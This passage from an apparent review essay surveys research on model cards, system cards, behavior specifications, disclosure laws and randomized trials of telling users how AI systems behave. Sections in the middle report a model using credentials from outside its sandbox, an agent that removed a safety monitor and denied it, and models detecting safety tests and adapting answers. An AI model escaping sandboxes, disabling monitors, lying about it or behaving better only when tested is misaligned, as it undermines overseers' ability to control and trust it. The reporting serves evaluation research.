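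In the first and larger of the two batches, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, so the estimated effect was close to zero. In the second, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the comparison group did not change significantly.

Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after both uploads, and that period was the same for the comparison models, which weakens Liang and colleagues' suggestion that the holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. The second batch had only 16 models, so a surge in downloads of a few of them could have moved the average considerably. The experiment is weak evidence that detailed cards increase downloads, and the researchers call for larger randomized studies.

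Even a clear increase in downloads would not have shown that users understood the models better, because a long card may attract users just by making a model look more professional. A card that corrected inflated expectations might reduce downloads, since some readers would realize the model was wrong for their purposes.

### What non-experts understood

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022). They interviewed ten experts in fields such as machine learning and AI ethics, and then 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Each analyst spent an hour thinking aloud while exploring two kinds of card for one model that labels sentences as positive or negative.

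The experts all doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard card or know what to do with the information. The analysts did worse than the researchers had expected. After reading the standard card, almost half of them could not correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it sorted text into categories but did not realize the categories were positive and negative. Another mistook the training dataset for the model. Three of the analysts who gave the right answer were unsure of it.

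People can't predict a model's output for a particular sentence if they don't know what kind of output it produces. Part of the problem was specific to this model. Other developers had adapted it from a more general one, so the relevant information was spread over two cards. Jargon and length are problems for model cards in general. One analyst reported losing patience after searching for something for 30 to 40 seconds.

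Warnings were also hard to use. One analyst agreed that unintended uses were important, but asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" Others found the material on safety and ethics too abstract. A card may therefore include a limitation that matters to readers without changing what they expect the model to do.

The researchers' own interactive card opened with a short summary in plain language. It defined technical terms, flagged results that came from very few examples, and let readers type in sentences to see how the model labeled them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. However, everyone saw the standard card first, then got a demonstration of the interactive one, so the extra time and help probably account for some of the improvement. Many of the features analysts liked, such as the summary and the definitions, would also work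 on a standard card.

Trying out sentences shows readers what the model does in cases they care about, which a list of error rates can't do. But readers may choose cases that don't reveal the model's problems. Someone who tests it only on ordinary product reviews won't discover that it mishandles sentences about religion. Crisan and colleagues supplied template sentences about sensitive groups, but the analysts largely preferred to write their own.

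Several analysts thought of a card mainly as a way to choose between models or explain one to colleagues. One imagined opening six or seven cards and ruling out the unsuitable models before trying the rest. Ruling out models this way requires only a rough idea of each one, so a card can be useful even if it doesn't help analysts predict particular outputs.

Neither Liang and colleagues nor Crisan and colleagues tested whether reading a model card improves such predictions. But researchers have run randomized trials of behavior descriptions, which are much shorter than model cards and easier to understand.

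### System cards and the Model Spec

The companies behind the major chatbots now publish system cards, which cover how a model behaves as well as how capable it is. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

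A result like this is more informative than a score on a mathematics test for a company that wants to hand work to an agent. A user who relied on the older model's figure would greatly overestimate the risk, which shows how quickly expectations can go out of date. But 3.1% is an average over scenarios that Anthropic designed, so the company still has to guess how often the problem will arise on its own systems, and in which tasks.

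A published behavior specification instead sets out how a developer wants its models to act. OpenAI revised its version, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces it as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

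Readers who use the Spec to predict how OpenAI's models will behave will sometimes be wrong. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied having done so.

Even a model that followed the Spec perfectly could be hard to predict. Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and the model is also supposed to consider context such as past chats. Two people who make the same request may therefore get different behavior, and users often can't see the developer's instructions.

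The five values can also conflict. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a passage about a user who wants to send an angry email and might later regret it. The model may raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. A reader can infer that the model should sometimes express doubts and leave the choice to the user, but it is harder to infer how likely regret must be before the model mentions it.

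Worked examples could help with such questions, but Mowshowitz argues that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so don't teach readers what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Easy examples can still correct readers who misunderstand the basic idea. But to predict close decisions, readers need to see examples from both sides of the boundary and know whether the model behaves as the examples prescribe.

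### What the law requires developers to publish

Some of this disclosure is now mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to publish a new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use when they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can include the information about a new model in a system card. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will also require large developers to publish safety frameworks.

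The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers must also give more detailed technical documentation to regulators on request, and some of it to companies that build products on the model, but they don't have to make it public. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, must give the organizations using those systems instructions that cover accuracy and foreseeable risks. This requirement starts in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

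These laws are better suited to holding developers accountable than to helping an individual predict what a chatbot will do. A summary of catastrophic risks can alert regulators and researchers to a dangerous model, but it would not have told Matt Robb whether a selling agent would check with him before inviting a buyer to his house. The AI Act requires that people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless it is obvious. But in the spaceship experiment by Kandul and colleagues, that knowledge did not make the AI's landings easier to predict.

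### When models recognize tests

Published test results help readers predict a model's behavior only if the model acts the same way in ordinary use as it did in the tests. Unlike a smile detector, a modern language model can often tell the two apart. OpenAI says this of its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognizes a test may give the answers evaluators expect instead of acting as it otherwise would.

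The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

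Published violation rates could be far too low if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the cases where it suspects a test and in 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases, evaluators will measure a rate of about 1.4% (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). If it suspects a test in only 5% of cases in ordinary use, the rate there will be about 9.6%. A user who relied on the published figure would expect about a seventh of the violations that occur.

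The 1% and 10% figures are invented, and the size of the real gap is unknown. The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test, not how often it changed its behavior as a result. If a model acts the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the published results still hold, but readers can't tell from the results alone whether it does.

Test recognition could also affect published results about a model's preferences. A dictator game with tokens is a textbook experiment, and a model that recognizes it may divide the tokens differently than it would divide a real bill on a user's behalf. A card that reported the model's average gift would then describe the experiment accurately but mislead readers about how the model would split the bill.

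Developers can make tests harder to recognize, for instance by giving the model realistic data and tool responses, since inconsistencies can reveal a test. The revised Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, instead instructs models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or an evaluation, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. If models followed this rule reliably, it would matter less whether they recognized a test, but developers would still have to check that they follow it, and models might recognize those tests too.

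Developers can also observe models outside tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them. Evidence from real use could give readers of a system card a better idea of what to expect, but it may become harder to collect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent's misbehavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

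## Randomized trials of telling users how a system behaves

In randomized trials, researchers have tested messages ranging from a single accuracy figure to a chart of a chatbot's likely personality. Most trials measured how people used the AI or felt about it, and few measured what people thought it would do next. An apparent correction of users' expectations may therefore be only a change in trust or reliance.

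### Telling people how accurate a system is

The simplest disclosure is a figure for overall accuracy. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) reports an early test of this, using an email assistant that highlighted sentences it classified as meeting requests. People in a pretest expected the assistant to be right about 75% of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50% to make sure it would disappoint. In the first experiment, some of the 116 participants saw a gauge stating this accuracy. They then estimated the assistant's accuracy at 68% on average, compared with 79% among those who did not see the gauge.

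The gauge moved expectations in the right direction, but even people who had just read the 50% figure had expectations that were 18 points too high. They may have given more weight to a short demonstration they had tried earlier, or answered based on how useful the assistant felt.

Whether an accuracy figure changes people's decisions depends on what they expected before. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 Americans read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed which contestant was genuine, saw GPT-4's guess, and could switch to it. The researchers selected the AI's guesses so that it was right about one, two or three of each participant's five transcripts. About half of participants learned the AI's score before deciding.

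| AI's accuracy | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy hidden | Switched to AI's guess, accuracy disclosed | Change from own first guesses, hidden | Change from own first guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When the accuracy was hidden, people expected the AI to get about three of the five transcripts right, whichever version they had. That was too high for the two weaker versions and correct for the best one. Disclosing the accuracy reduced switching to the weaker versions and made no clear difference for the best. This is consistent with the figure correcting people's expectations, because a message that only made people wary of AI would have reduced switching to the best version too.

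The effect on people's final answers is less clear. With the weakest AI, participants who did not know its accuracy ended up 5 points less accurate than their own first guesses, while those who knew it lost no accuracy. But the two groups finished with almost the same accuracy, 26% and 25%, because the informed group happened to make worse first guesses. Informed participants finished ahead only with the 40% version, at 44% against 38%. Even people who knew the AI had been right about one transcript in five switched to its answer 14% of the time, although picking a contestant at random would have been more accurate.

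An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes to expect. In their second experiment, Kocielnik and colleagues had 325 people handle 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant, each of which was right about ten of them. One version raised 8 false alarms and missed 2 requests, so 5 of the 13 emails it highlighted contained a request and 5 of the 7 others did not. The other version raised 2 false alarms and missed 8 requests, so 5 of the 7 emails it highlighted contained a request and 5 of the 13 others did not.

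A gauge reading 50% would be accurate for both versions, but users of the version with more false alarms should have doubted the highlights, while users of the version that missed more requests should have read the unhighlighted emails closely. Users rated the version with more false alarms 71% accurate and the other 58%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that this is because a wrong highlight is easy to ignore, whereas users have to schedule a missed request by hand. The ratings may also have differed because users of the version that missed more requests had 13 real ones to deal with, compared with seven for the other users.

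### Describing a system's weak spots

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposed behavior descriptions, which can tell people where an AI system makes mistakes. One example is a notice that a spam filter wrongly flags 53% of marketing emails.

Cabrera and colleagues argued that a good description is simple enough to remember and actionable, meaning that it helps users decide both whether to override the AI and what to do instead. They also argued that developers should reserve descriptions for failures that are common or have serious consequences, because people start to ignore constant alerts.

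Describing a known failure can help users before developers are able to fix it. Fixing it can be difficult because retraining a neural network to remove one failure can cause others, and the necessary data may be expensive or hard to find. Developers can revise the descriptions with each update, as with model cards.

The researchers recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and assigned 25 to each combination of three tasks and three conditions. Everyone labeled 30 cases, either without help, with an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate, or with the same AI plus descriptions of its behavior. These descriptions appeared on ten cases, five from each of two types on which the AI did badly. Typical descriptions were that the AI was 20% accurate for this type of case, or that it confused two categories 80% of the time.

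| Task | Weak types of case | Accuracy with AI and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher than without AI (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 points), but below the AI's own |
| Labeling satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference from the other groups |
| Identifying birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | Higher than without AI (0 to 16 points), and above the AI's own |

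The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had prepared. It answered 19 of the 20 ordinary cases correctly, two of the five in one weak type and one of the five in the other. Its accuracy was therefore 73% (22 of 30), but participants had read that it was 90%. Both groups with an AI saw the same inflated figure, so it should not favor either group, but an accurate figure might have led both to rely on the AI less.

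The overall gains in the table are relative to people working without AI. People with descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who had the AI alone, which is the comparison that isolates the effect of the descriptions. With groups of about 25, the trial could detect only a large difference, so it doesn't establish how much the descriptions added.

### How the descriptions helped

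The descriptions most clearly helped participants correct known failures. People without AI could often tell the two woodpeckers apart, but those who had the AI without a description did significantly worse because they accepted its mistakes. Participants who read that the AI confused the two species avoided this drop in accuracy. The description also suggested a correction, since a bird the AI labeled as one woodpecker was probably the other.

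In the review task, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the types of review where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew that the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. Yet a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every case with a description and accepted it elsewhere would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. Participants averaged less than 73%. Telling them to choose the opposite of the AI's answer might have helped more than telling them how often it was right.

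People labeled about 90% of the satellite images correctly without help, and those who used the AI without a disclosure could already see when it had mistaken a glacier for a cloud, so there was little for a disclosure to correct. A disclosure helps only if users would otherwise miss the problem and can act on it once they know.

Descriptions of some cases also led people to rely more on the AI in the others, which the researchers had not expected. This makes sense if people took the absence of a description as a sign that the AI was likely to be right. The AI was right in 73% of all cases but 95% of those without a description, so relying on it more in those cases was justified. In the review task, the gain over unaided participants came mainly from the cases without a description.

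The evidence for this second effect is weaker. On ordinary bird cases, the two groups with an AI did not differ significantly, and on ordinary reviews the researchers report significant differences only in comparisons with the group that had no AI. The effect could also do harm outside an experiment. In the trial, every type of case where the AI was weak had a description, but a real developer will know only some of a system's weaknesses. Users who assume the AI is reliable wherever no weakness is described would then rely on it too much in the cases the developer had missed.

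The trial was run when most such tools sorted things into categories. Chatbot requests are harder to divide into recognizable types, and they often have no single correct answer. Cabrera and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They suggested that a description could report a pattern of output, such as a captioning system's tendency to describe mountain climbing as skiing, instead of an accuracy figure, but they tested only statements about accuracy.

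### General warnings

A notice that an AI can make mistakes is easier to write than a description of its behavior, but it gives users no way to find the mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. It gets only 5 of the 20 cases of one recognizable type right, and 75 of the other 80. A user working alone gets 60% of cases right, whatever their type.

A user who accepts every answer makes 80 correct decisions. If a general warning leads the user to override 30 answers at random, the expected total falls to 74 (0.8 × 70 + 0.6 × 30). If a specific disclosure leads the user to override the 20 answers in the weak type, the expected total rises to 87 (75 + 0.6 × 20). Both messages make the user rely less on the AI, so a researcher who measured only trust or overall acceptance could mistake the harmful general warning for a success.

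Relying less on an AI across the board is the right response when the AI is worse than its user. The weakest lie detector was worse than its users, and its accuracy figure gave them a reason to ignore it. Users can't tell from a warning without a figure whether the AI is worse than they are.

A general warning may not lower trust. In the preregistered study *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 photos of skin lesions. Participants saw a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Those who estimated the AI's performance most accurately earned a bonus.

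Participants first went through one of five introductions. One contained no example predictions. Three showed, respectively, predictions with high confidence, predictions with low confidence, and one of each. The last had one of each and also showed that blurring, rotating or brightening a photo could change the prediction considerably, even though the lesion was the same. Participants could learn from this last introduction that the AI was fragile, but not which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

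People who got this warning trusted the predictions about 6 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, than people who had seen no examples. They also estimated the AI's accuracy about 6 points higher. Their answers to check questions suggest that they had noticed the warning. But they had also received more information of other kinds, so the fairest comparison is with people who saw the same two examples without the warning. The difference between those two groups was not significant, so the warning itself may not have affected trust.

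Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration, as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's performance on the cases they saw. Each person received one of five sets of cases. Which set they received explained about a third of the variation in this distance, while the introduction explained about 3%. The researchers conclude that the cases people experience matter more than what they learn beforehand.

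That conclusion is too strong, because the set of cases also determined the performance that the ratings were compared with. The distance between ratings and performance would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings. The set explained 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction explained about 5%. Repeated-use experiments compare the effects of stated and experienced accuracy more directly.

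### Choosing between AI systems

Disclosure can also help people choose between systems. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which 330 people made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten new AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called "lemons" after economists' term for a product with hidden defects, were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

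Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each. This was a partial disclosure, because a third of the lemons also had a high score. A low score always meant a lemon. To judge how well people used the scores, the researchers compared them with an ideal user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If *λ* is the share of lemons in the market, the probability that a system with a high score is good is

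(1 − *λ*) / ((1 − *λ*) + *λ*/3).

With three lemons, 87.5% of high-scoring systems (0.7/0.8) are not lemons. The table compares this share with what participants did when they delegated.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Lemons among high-scoring systems | Delegations to a lemon, no scores | Delegations to a lemon, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 33.3% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
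| 9 | 75.0% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

In the first two markets, participants with scores avoided lemons about as well as the scores should have allowed, or better. Erlei and colleagues judge the share of lemons chosen to be 15 percentage points too high with six lemons and 55 points too high with nine. But they appear to have compared it with high-scoring lemons as a share of all ten systems. If the benchmark is instead the share of lemons among high-scoring systems, the only ones a sensible user would consider, the excess is about 1 point with six lemons and about 10 points with nine.

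With the scores, users made about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten when three systems were lemons and 0.8 more when six were. The gain was not significant when nine were lemons. In that market, even a system with a high score was right only 34% of the time on average (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 15%), while the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The ideal user would therefore have stopped delegating.

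Participants with and without scores, taken together, still delegated about a third of their decisions when nine systems were lemons, and about 60% when only three were. The scores helped people choose a better AI, but made no significant difference to how often they delegated in any of the markets.

Another group faced nine lemons but also saw a data quality score that identified the one good system with certainty. These 30 people could have used a 90% accurate system every time, yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. As a result, they made about five fewer correct decisions out of 30 than if they had always delegated to it. They may have overestimated their own ability or wanted to stay in control. Disclosure had already removed their uncertainty about which system to use, so more information about the AI might not make them less reluctant to delegate.

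### Trust without better use

The way people use an AI can also change without a clear change in how they feel about it. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, behavior descriptions helped people catch the AI's mistakes with woodpeckers, but people with and without the descriptions did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it, or whether they would use it again.

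The opposite happened among users of the email assistant. Kocielnik and colleagues tested the accuracy gauge alongside two other designs, example sentences showing the assistant's decisions and a slider that made it highlight more or fewer requests. People spent only about 15 seconds looking at them. Among users of the version that missed many requests, acceptance was 5.2 on a seven-point scale for those who had seen one of the designs and 4.6 for those who had not. The designs made no clear difference for the version with many false alarms, which had disappointed people less.

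The designs did not make people faster or more accurate at handling their emails. The slider had the clearest effect on acceptance, even though moving it could not improve the assistant's performance, which was fixed in advance. The gauge's effect was borderline. Preparing people for disappointment may keep them using a product, but that benefits them only if the product is worth using.

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested a disclosure for people who design their own chatbots. Eighty participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on a small Llama model from Meta. They predicted where the chatbot would fall on eight scales between opposite traits, such as empathetic and unempathetic. Then 42 saw a chart predicting the chatbot's traits, while the others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with the chatbot for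 ten minutes and revise the instructions.

To make the chart, the researchers used the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They had the model answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or to be detached. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction, *b*, associated with the trait. They then took the activations, *a*, at the end of the participant's instructions and calculated how far these pointed in that direction:

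score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖.

Scores were positive if the instructions pushed the model towards empathy and negative if they pushed it away from it. The researchers rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. Their predictions still correlated with the scores (0.68 for empathy), so they knew roughly which instructions would make a chatbot warmer, but they misjudged by how much.

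However, the scores are also predictions, based on the model's internal state before any conversation. In tests with artificial instructions, they tracked the requested level of empathy or toxicity well, sycophancy moderately, and hallucination poorly. The researchers also had to convert participants' ratings to the scale of the scores, which they acknowledge may have made people look worse at predicting than they were. The study therefore does not establish that participants were wrong about how the chatbots behaved on all 11 traits it counts as misjudged.

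Participants rated the chart's helpfulness 6.0 out of 7. Those who saw it trusted their chatbot more at the end of the session than those who didn't (5.6 compared with 5.1). This is odd, because the chart gave many of them bad news, such as that their chatbot was more sycophantic than they had expected. But the increase in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, so some of the gap may have existed before anyone saw the chart.

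The chart did not change how people designed their chatbots. Participants wrote an average of 1.6 versions of their instructions with or without it, and the final versions had similar scores. One person had asked for honesty, saw from the chart that the instructions had not achieved it, and then got false information from the chatbot. The chart may have been right in that case, but it did not show which words to change. Karny and colleagues asked participants to predict the chatbot's traits only before showing the chart, so the trial did not measure whether the chart corrected those predictions.

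### When expectations change the behavior

In the other trials, the researchers had fixed the AI's answers or their accuracy in advance, so participants' beliefs could not change how well it performed. But a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, which depends partly on what the user expects. For example, someone who expects sympathy may confide in a chatbot and get a warm reply, while someone who expects a tool may type a short command and get a short answer. Both then have evidence that they were right, although they are using the same model.

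A disclosure can therefore become outdated by changing how people use the system. Suppose a chatbot endorses 60% of bad business plans when users ask for approval and 20% when they ask for criticism. At first, 80% of users ask for approval, so it endorses 52% of bad plans overall (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%). The developer publishes that figure, and alarmed users start asking for criticism, until only 30% ask for approval. The chatbot now endorses 32% of bad plans, so users who still expect 52% overestimate the rate.

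These numbers are invented, but they show why how a developer words a disclosure matters. The 52% figure depends on how people phrase their questions. A statement that gave both 60% and 20% would stay true however users responded, and users could also learn from it how to get a more critical answer. It would be a behavior description in which the user controls the type of case.

Researchers who test disclosures on live chatbots need to distinguish users who learn to predict the model from users who learn to steer it. They can ask all participants to predict replies to the same fixed messages, much as He and colleagues showed all their participants the exact instructions given to the AI. They can then compare the participants' own conversations to see whether the disclosure changed what people wrote and the replies they got. Karny and colleagues let people talk to a live chatbot and found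 no significant difference in how many messages the two groups sent. But they calculated the trait scores from the instructions alone, so they could not use the scores to tell whether the two groups' conversations had diverged.

Asking people what they expect can also influence what they do next. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked most participants to estimate the AI's accuracy at the end of the experiment, but asked a few small extra groups before they decided whether to switch to the AI's guesses. The estimates were similar, at about three correct guesses out of five. With the weakest AI, however, people asked beforehand switched at a significantly different rate from those asked at the end.

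## Experiments that teach with example outputs

Users can also learn what to expect from an AI from examples of its outputs, but what they learn depends on which ones they see. Someone who saw only one of GPT-4o's two wagers in the experiment by He and colleagues would think the model was cautious or bold, depending on the wager, while seeing both would suggest that it responds to the odds.

### Which examples to show

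Examples of typical cases show people what an AI usually does, but people may have predicted those cases anyway. Examples of failures show them where to be careful, although people who see only failures may come to expect them everywhere. Pairs of similar cases that the AI handles differently help people find where its behavior changes.

Flattering samples mislead users because they hide how often the AI fails. A developer can find ten impressive outputs whether the system succeeds 50% or 95% of the time. Even an honest set can misrepresent the failure rate if it includes extra failures because they are instructive, so users also need to know how common each kind of case is.

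*It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) reports early evidence that practicing on a few examples from a model can help people predict when it will succeed or fail, and what it will answer. The model in the study answered questions about images. The explanations tested did not help.

Later evidence was more mixed. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked 631 people to predict which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of about 150 photos. The classifier had mislabeled two-thirds of the photos. Some participants also saw four example photos, two from each category.

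To find helpful examples, the researchers used another model as a simulated learner and chose the photos most likely to lead it to the classifier's actual answer. For instance, when the classifier had labeled a photo of a barn as a flagpole, the helpful examples were photos of barns and flagpoles that would lead the simulated learner to the same mistake. Other participants saw examples that varied randomly in how helpful they were.

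Without any help, participants correctly predicted 85% of the classifier's correct labels but only 33% of its mistakes. They mostly assumed it would choose the same labels they would, which resembles self-projection. Adding examples made no significant difference on average. Helpful examples worked better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly better when it was wrong, the cases where participants' expectations most needed correcting.

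Without help, people predicted 33% of the classifier's mistakes and 85% of its correct labels. People who saw helpful examples together with maps of the areas that had influenced the classifier predicted 44% of its mistakes and 79% of its correct labels. Yang and colleagues found that the maps, rather than the examples, helped people catch mistakes. Overall prediction accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, but only because mistakes were common in the test. If the classifier were right 75% of the time, the same rates would give a prediction accuracy of 72% without help (0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 33%) and 70% with it.

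### Choosing examples with a model of the learner

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, wanted to teach people when to hand a question to an AI and when to answer it themselves. They treated the choice of teaching examples as an optimization problem. Testing every possible set of examples on people would take far too long, so they modeled what a person would learn from each set.

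Their simulated learner starts with a habit, such as using the AI whenever a question looks hard. Each teaching example adds a memory with a lesson, either "use the AI" or "answer it yourself", and a radius that determines how similar a new question must be for the lesson to apply. If several remembered examples are close enough to a new question, the learner follows the lesson with the most weight, and more similar examples count for more. If none are close enough, the learner falls back on the habit.

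If the learner remembers a soccer question that the AI got wrong, they will answer the next soccer question without the AI. But they will follow their old habit on a question about opera, because nothing they remember is similar enough.

The researchers' algorithm then selects examples in four steps:

1. For each question in a large collection, determine whether the person or the AI is more likely to answer correctly. This gives the right lesson for that question.
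2. Start with no examples, so that the simulated learner acts on habit alone.
3. Try adding each possible example with each possible radius, and calculate how many mistakes the learner and the AI would then make together.
4. Keep the example and radius that reduce mistakes the most, and repeat from step 3 until the set is full.

In the strict version of the algorithm, a radius is allowed only if every question within it has the same right lesson.

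This algorithm is greedy, meaning it takes the best next step without planning ahead, so it can miss the best combination. However, Mozannar and colleagues proved that the strict version achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction in mistakes. If the best nine examples would cut mistakes from 40 to 20, the strict version would cut them to about 27 at worst.

The proof applies to a simulated learner that never forgets a lesson or applies it too widely. In a simulation of photo labeling, four examples raised the accuracy of such a learner working with an AI from 91.0% to 96.3%.

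Teaching real people takes more than showing them the examples. In the researchers' procedure, a participant first answers the question or hands it to the AI, then learns the right answer, the AI's answer and which choice would have been better. The participant next sees two contrasting examples, one just inside the radius and one just outside it, along with words typical of the questions inside. Finally, the participant writes down a rule for when to use the AI.

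### What participants learned

Mozannar and colleagues tested the procedure on 150 people who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the rest, so they knew what participants should learn. One group of 50 studied nine examples chosen by the algorithm. A second group studied examples chosen with LIME, which identifies the words that most influence a model's output. A third group received no teaching.

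Everyone then got 15 questions, seven of which the AI could answer correctly. The taught groups had to decide whether to use the AI without seeing its answer, while the untaught group could see the answer first.

Of the 50 people taught with the algorithm's examples, 25 correctly identified where the AI went wrong, compared with 14 of 50 in the LIME group. Of the other 25, 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of its topic. One such rule was that the AI was good at "people", when it was good at musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

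The table shows participants' scores from 0 to 100, with partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Group | All questions | Questions they answered themselves | Questions they gave to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Taught with the algorithm's examples | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| – with accurate lessons | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| – with inaccurate lessons | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

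Teaching made almost no difference to the overall score, although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. People who wrote accurate lessons scored 9 points higher than those who did not, but the lessons may not be the cause, because careful readers are likely to write better lessons and also to answer more questions correctly.

The last column gives more reason to doubt the benefit. Each of the AI's answers was entirely right or entirely wrong, so this score is the percentage of the questions people gave to the AI that it answered correctly. Giving it questions at random would have produced a score of about 47. Even people with accurate lessons scored only 53, although they had their own notes on the screen. They had a better idea of where the AI failed, but often did not act on it.

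The examples may have been part of the problem, because the researchers chose them without data on which questions people could answer alone. In one of their simulations, a taught learner's accuracy was 6 points below the best possible when the algorithm had this data and 13 points below when it didn't. An untaught learner's accuracy was 17 points below.

Mozannar and colleagues also warn that someone who faked the AI's answers during teaching could lead people to adopt any rule about when to rely on the AI.

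### Describing the pattern in words

Half of the participants had failed to find the pattern, so in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe it. They first collected data on how well people did a task alone and on when people chose to use the AI. Their algorithm then represented each case as a list of numbers, with similar cases close together, and searched for groups of neighboring cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little.

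To describe a region, the language model compared 15 cases from inside it with five from outside. The algorithm then looked for a case outside the region that fit the description well and a case inside that fit it badly, and the language model revised its description using these counterexamples. For a region of empty highways at night, the first description covered the road, the time and the weather but not the lack of traffic. One counterexample was a busy city street at night. After two revisions, the description specified an "uncongested highway".

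In the main experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos with the help of an AI. Everyone first read a card listing the AI's accuracy overall and on several types of photo. During onboarding, participants also practiced on a photo from each region and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw a description of the region, advice on whether to use the AI there, and more photos from it.

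| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% |
| People with AI, practice on another method's examples, no descriptions | 80.4% |
| People with AI, full onboarding | 82.6% |

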